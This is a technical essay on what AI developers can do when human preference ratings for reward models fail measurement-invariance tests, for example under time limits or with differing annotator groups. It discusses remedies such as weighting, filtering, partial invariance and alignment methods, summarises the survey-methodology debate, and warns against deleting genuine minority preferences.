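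Statistical tests can detect damage that accuracy doesn't reveal. Wu detected 10% corruption by comparing the score distributions of several reward models trained on each version of the data, and a test on a single model reliably detected 20%. Both tests need a reward model or dataset known to be clean. A developer who suspects the time limit can get a reference by having a few hundred of the held-out pairs relabeled without it, then check the reward model's accuracy and margin on those pairs. A smaller margin alone could mean that the training choices were noisier, but if accuracy is clearly lower on the untimed labels than on the timed ones, the reward model has probably learned something specific to the time limit.

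## What to do when invariance fails

A developer whose data fail an invariance test can collect new answers, correct the old ones, change the reward model or do nothing. The best option depends on what failed. Many failures are too small to affect anything the developer does, so it makes sense to check whether this one matters before choosing a remedy.

### Checking whether the failure changes a decision

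Suppose a developer must choose between two AI systems. Annotators rated system A last year without a time limit and system B this year with one. The tone ratings have since failed the scalar test, because hurried annotators rate tone about 0.8 points lower.

| System | Session | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness | Tone | Average of all four | Average without tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
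| A | Untimed | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | Timed | 5.3 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

System A wins when all four criteria are counted, but system B wins when tone is left out, so the developer has to deal with the failure. A stays ahead if any other single criterion is left out, so the reversal isn't just due to having fewer ratings. If annotators had rated both systems under the time limit, A would have scored 4.2 for tone and 4.8 overall, and B would have won with or without tone, so the developer could have ignored the shift.

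Leaving out tone is a useful check but does not yet fix the problem, because System B's tone may really be worse and dropping the criterion would hide that. Before choosing B, the developer should have annotators rate the tone of A's answers again under the time limit, and should calculate a confidence interval for the gap between the systems.

For factor models, *Evaluating Sensitivity of Parameters of Interest to Measurement Invariance* offers a quicker check called the EPC-interest. It estimates how much a comparison would change if one intercept or loading were allowed to differ between groups, and it requires fitting only the scalar model, which holds them equal. In a simulation with three indicators and 500 people per group, the true difference between two groups was 0.2, but one intercept also differed by 0.3. The scalar model estimated the difference as 0.31, and the EPC-interest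 was −0.11, which corrects the estimate almost exactly. When the intercept differed by 0.8, the EPC-interest overcorrected by about 0.05. According to the paper, a model can pass the usual tests of fit while the comparison is badly biased, so the check is also useful when a model passes.

To check whether the failure affects a reward model, the developer can train one version on all the data and another without the shifted items, then have each pick the best of the same 16 responses to each prompt. Some picks will differ by chance, so the developer also needs versions trained without an equal number of randomly chosen items. If leaving out the shifted items changes 12% of the picks and leaving out random items changes 11%, the failure hardly matters for training.

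### When the answers are mostly noise

If annotators favour the same answers across contexts but are less consistent in one, the developer can repeat the judgements from that context, give them less weight or drop them.

Repeating each question is the safest option and the most expensive. Someone who picks the answer they prefer 85% of the time will pick it in at least two of three independent tries 94% of the time. Repetition only removes random slips, so if the majority answer in timed tries keeps differing from the majority answer in untimed ones, something other than noise is causing the difference.

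A developer can keep all the data by weighting each judgement's contribution to the training loss according to how consistent the annotator and the item are, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. The weights can differ a lot. If a time limit halves the noise scale (a lower scale means less consistent choices), a timed choice between two similar answers provides only about a quarter as much information as an untimed one. But a weighted model still uses the same noise scale for all choices, so it underestimates the differences between scores. The developer can avoid this by fitting a separate noise scale for each context.

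Dropping annotators or items is simple, and Ghafouri and colleagues think it works best when a few identifiable ones cause the problem. They suggest several ways to set the cut-off. One is to measure how much attentive annotators vary on clear cases and set the cut-off 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above their average difference. Another is to work backwards from the smallest difference that would change the training signal.

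Dropping inconsistent annotators can also change whose views the data contain. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher than the other half, so keeping only their ratings would make the data stricter as well as cleaner. Dropping the items that people judge inconsistently is also risky, because those are often the hard cases, and the reward model would then learn mainly from easy ones.

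Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting improves a reward model. A developer could test this by training one model on everyone's answers, one on the consistent annotators' answers, and one on answers from a random sample of annotators the same size as the consistent group. Many annotators, including inconsistent ones, should label the test pairs, because a test set labelled only by consistent annotators would favour the model trained on their answers.

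### When people read a criterion differently

If some annotators take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean supportive, more data and better noise models won't help. The developer can rewrite the criterion or split it in two.

Rewriting the question makes sense when its designers intended one of the readings. It takes little work, but it can accidentally change the question's meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of changing "Is this response accurate?" to "Is this response accurate and complete?", which adds a second criterion. The developer should therefore have annotators rate some answers under both wordings before comparing new ratings with old ones. If the two groups still disagree about the same prompts once they share a definition, they probably have different values, and rewriting won't resolve the disagreement.

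Splitting the rating in two makes sense when both readings matter. Annotators rate how informative an answer is and, separately, how supportive it is. This takes longer, and the developer has to decide how much each rating counts, which annotators previously decided for themselves. If the two ratings correlate with each other almost as strongly as each correlates with a repeat of the same rating, annotators aren't distinguishing them, and the split hasn't helped.

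### When only a few items shift

*Partial invariance*, which lets only the shifted items differ between contexts, solved the problem in the earlier example, where annotators became stricter about tone. Researchers have long disagreed about whether it is enough in general. De Beuckelaer and Swinnen suggest that it gained acceptance partly because people came to believe that surveys can rarely be fully invariant.

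*Evaluating Sensitivity of Parameters of Interest to Measurement Invariance* sets the minimum at two stable indicators for each latent quantity. With only one, the estimated change in annotators' average value depends entirely on that item. A second item provides a check. Suppose the loadings are 1.0 for accuracy and 0.9 for completeness. If annotators value the answers 0.5 units less, the accuracy rating should fall by 0.5 points and the completeness rating by 0.45. If the accuracy rating falls by 0.5 and the completeness rating stays the same, at least one of the items isn't stable. Two items can still give matching estimates because both shifted, so more items are better, and the tester still needs a reason to trust them as anchors.

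Partial invariance corrects the latent averages but not the raw ratings, so a developer who still averages the four raw ratings keeps the bias. *Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups*, a simulation study, found that unequal intercepts substantially distort differences between plain averages, while unequal loadings have only small effects.

For training a reward model, the priorities are nearly the opposite. When a developer turns ratings into comparisons between answers from the same session, a shifted intercept cancels out, but a smaller loading still narrows the gaps the reward model learns.

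With three or more contexts, partial invariance can also mean comparing different pairs of contexts on different items. If tone shifts under a time limit and clarity shifts on phones, the timed and untimed sessions share three stable criteria (clarity, accuracy and completeness), but the timed and phone sessions share only accuracy and completeness.

### When many items shift slightly

Sometimes nearly all the items differ a little across contexts, so none stands out. Asparouhov and Muthén introduced the *alignment method* for this case in 2014. It starts with the configural model and searches for the latent averages and variances that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across contexts. This doesn't affect the fit, because it only changes the unit and zero point of each context's latent scale. The method penalises each remaining difference by roughly its square root,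 so a few large differences add less to the total penalty than many moderate ones.

*Approximate Bayesian invariance* instead assumes that every item shifts a little and that the shifts follow a normal distribution around zero, with a small variance that the analyst usually chooses. This amounts to penalising the squared shifts. Suppose all loadings are 1 and hurried annotators' ratings fall by 0.5 for accuracy, 0.5 for clarity, 0.4 for completeness and 1.3 for tone.

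| Assumed change in annotators' average value | Shifts left over in the four criteria | Sum of square roots | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.4, −1.3 | 3.19 | 2.35 |
| −0.5 | 0, 0, +0.1, −0.8 | 1.21 | 0.65 |
| −0.675 | +0.175, +0.175, +0.275, −0.625 | 2.15 | 0.53 |

In this simplified version, alignment gives −0.5 and treats tone as an exception, while the Bayesian method gives about −0.675, the plain average of the four changes. Four criteria are too few to show which assumption about the shifts is right. A tester can run both methods. If they lead to different decisions, the result depends on the assumption and needs better anchors.

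Asparouhov and Muthén first suggested that groups are usually comparable if no more than 20% of the loadings and intercepts differ, and later accepted higher shares. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, tested how much alignment matters, using answers about social and political trust from 546,954 people in 39 countries in the European Social Survey. When Bratt compared countries within a survey round, plain averages and alignment scores correlated at .98 or more. Within single countries over time, the correlation was usually as high, but for political trust it fell to .90 in the UK and .79 in Belgium. Alignment will often make little difference, but the only way to know is to run it. The plain averages also had confidence intervals that were too narrow.

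Bratt also found a context effect that alignment missed. During the pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. People in those countries reported much less trust in that round than in the rounds before and after, probably because people give more socially desirable answers to an interviewer. In a comparison of 23 countries, alignment flagged only 18% of the parameters for political trust in that round, compared with 27% in the round before and 23% in the round after. As with annotators who become harsher on every criterion, a shift like this can be detected only with outside information, such as data from people who answer both ways.

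### When preferences really depend on the context

If the weights in a choice model have changed and the change is genuine, a single reward function will be wrong in at least one context. In the earlier example of changed preferences, 73% of unhurried annotators chose a more accurate but shorter answer, compared with 38% of hurried ones. A model fitted to equal numbers of both predicts 55% for each group, so it recommends the accurate answer even to hurried people, most of whom prefer the longer, less accurate one.

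The remedy is to make the context an input to the reward model, so that the weights can depend on it. This takes a lot of data if the model has to learn every weight again in every context. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, reduce the amount for robots by separating what people want from when it matters. Someone who values safety wants a robot arm to stay away from a hot stove but doesn't care about the distance when the stove is off. The method has three steps:

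1. For one feature at a time, such as distance from the stove, people see two situations and say in which one the robot respects that feature better, or that the two are equal.
2. A small network learns from these answers to turn the raw feature into a *calibrated feature*. When the stove is off, every distance should get the same value.
3. People compare whole situations, and the model learns how much weight to give each calibrated feature.

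If preferences change, only the third step has to be repeated. In simulations of a robot carrying a block, a cup or a utensil, the method was up to 15% more accurate than methods that learn the effects of context implicitly, when each had 5 to 10 comparisons for the third step. It matched their accuracy with a tenth as many comparisons. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features instead of one. The simulated people's preferences had the form the method assumes, which probably helped.

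Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also had 12 people answer 100 questions about each of two features. Participants then rated four unlabelled versions of each feature: the raw version and versions trained on their first 25, first 50 and all 100 answers. They rated all the trained versions as closer to their preferences than the raw one, but ratings improved little after 50 answers. The study didn't compare the method with other methods or test a finished reward function on people. Participants also differed in their preferences. Six wanted much the same relation between a utensil's sharpness and its distance from a person, and the other six described five different relations.

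The method needs features that people can understand. In the simulations, it sometimes failed to learn that a feature had stopped mattering, for example when the stove was off. For AI answers, a researcher might ask an equivalent question by showing people one request from someone in a hurry and another from someone with time, each with an answer, and asking which answer has the more suitable length.

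A reward model can only use a context that it can observe. If an assistant can't tell that a user is in a hurry, learning what hurried people want won't help it. The bigger risk is that the change in preferences was an artifact. If hurried annotators like tidy bullet points because they didn't read the text, a context-aware reward model will learn to favor tidy bullet points for hurried users. The developer can check by asking people again once they have had time to read the answer. Context belongs in the reward model only if the declaration allows it to matter. If it must not matter, the developer can instead train the language model to treat matched prompts alike.

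### Averaging over contexts

A developer could avoid all these choices by collecting answers in many contexts and averaging them. Random-utility models, including the Bradley-Terry model, support this approach by treating each choice as a stable preference plus a random part. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference for A. Averaging is appealing when people construct their preferences as they answer, because there is then no reason to treat the answers from any single context as the true ones.

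But averaging removes only the effects that differ between contexts. Suppose each context shifts an estimated score difference by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.4, and all the contexts share a bias of 0.3. The typical error with $n$ contexts is

$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + \frac{0.4^2}{n}}$$

which is 0.50 with one context, 0.36 with four and 0.32 with sixteen. It never falls below 0.3. If a company pays annotators for each judgement, they may hurry whatever the wording or format, and averaging over twenty wordings won't show what they would choose with more time.

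Ghafouri and colleagues' objection to noise models also applies to averaging, since an average can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference. The average also depends on which contexts the developer sampled and how often, so the sampling implicitly decides which contexts matter most. Averaging works best when the developer can choose contexts with opposite biases, such as by showing each answer on the left half of the time.

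### Whether comparisons need invariance at all

Some researchers think that invariance tests block too many useful comparisons. Critics often call the standard strict, mostly because it requires equal loadings and intercepts. In *Non-invariance?*, an article about comparing values across countries, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argued that the problem of non-invariance is overstated. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of that article's main arguments are wrong.

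One argument is that a country can fail an invariance test because its answers cluster at one end of the scale. If nearly everyone chooses 1 or 2 out of 7, the answers vary little, so the correlations between questions shrink. *Against the Mainstream*, a later response by the critics, describes non-invariance as an arithmetic consequence of comparing groups with different averages on a bounded scale. Meuleman and colleagues answer that factor models for ordered categories already deal with this. The same issue applies to preference data, where ratings of good AI answers may well pile up at 6 and 7, so a tester should use an ordered-category model before blaming the annotators.

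Welzel and colleagues also argue that an index of values is a sum of parts the researcher has chosen, much as total alcohol consumption is a sum of beer, wine and spirits. On this view, the parts don't have to correlate, so it doesn't matter if a factor model fits them badly. Meuleman and colleagues think this approach has too little theoretical support and makes an index harder to validate. The argument is stronger for an AI developer, who may decide that quality is 40% accuracy and 20% each of three other criteria. The four ratings then don't need a common factor. But a 5 for accuracy still has to mean the same thing in both sessions, so the developer has to test each criterion separately, using repeats and anchors.

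Another argument is that averaging over thousands of people cancels individual errors. Bratt's results support this for many comparisons between countries, but he warns that systematic errors remain. The argument applies less well to training. A reward model learns from the pattern of judgements across answers, and a language model trained on its scores learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. An error that barely affects a national average could therefore have a large effect on the language model.

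Critics would rather judge a measure by whether it correlates with other variables as theory predicts. *The mismeasure of culture* (Kusano et al., 2025) applies this test to the General System Justification scale, which measures how fair and legitimate people think their society is. The scale fails invariance tests across 30 countries, but countries' average scores correlated at .60 with an index of governance quality, which suggests that the differences between countries are real. Alignment reduced the standard deviation between countries from 0.70 to 0.14 and weakened that correlation.

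Meuleman and colleagues object that such correlations already assume that the scores are comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues, in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, agree with the critics that a narrow use of invariance tests can mislead, but make a similar objection. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on the paper by Kusano and colleagues, supports this objection with a simulation based on their data. Shifted intercepts could weaken, inflate or hide the correlations, depending on the direction of the bias. A developer who checks a reward model against users' clicks could have the same problem. If annotators and users both skim, their choices will agree because of that shared habit rather than because they reflect the same preferences.

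Robitzsch and Lüdtke go further and argue that a valid comparison requires neither full nor partial invariance. When items shift by different amounts, the data don't determine a single true difference between groups, and each method defines that difference in its own way. In their view, as Bratt reports, testing helps researchers understand their data but can't replace the non-statistical work of showing that a measure means the same thing in each group. This applies fully to inferred preferences, since choosing between −0.5 and −0.675 in the alignment example meant choosing how to define the difference. The assumption behind that choice should be stated openly, and the test is still worth running.

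Kusano and colleagues also point out that invariance testing grew out of concern for fairness in selecting individuals, as in exams and hiring. They think it suits that purpose better than comparing cultures. A reward model affects how an AI system treats each user, which is closer to selecting individuals than to comparing national averages. By their reasoning, invariance should matter a good deal when the contexts differ in who the user is.

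### Differences that should stay in the data

Most of the remedies above involve deleting or adjusting data that don't fit, but some of those data reflect real differences in preference. Suppose 90 annotators speak one variety of English and 10 speak another, and the two groups agree on all but five of a hundred prompts. A test for differential item functioning may flag those five. If the developer drops them, the remaining data pass the test, but the reward model is no longer trained on the prompts where the smaller group wanted something different.

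Kusano and colleagues make the same complaint about researchers who remove questions or whole countries until a scale passes the invariance test. Bratt says that omitting groups can amount to fitting the data to the theory, and suggests using the differences between groups to check whether a finding holds across contexts. Adjusting for annotators' severity carries a similar risk because it could remove meaningful differences, such as when Black annotators saw more hate in comments about Black people.

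A developer who deletes data that failed an invariance test should have another reason for each deletion, such as an ambiguous sentence or a time limit too short for reading the answers. It also helps to count how many annotators are removed from each group. If a filter removes 10% of annotators overall but 30% of those from one country, the developer should interview some of the annotators removed from that country before training on the remaining data.
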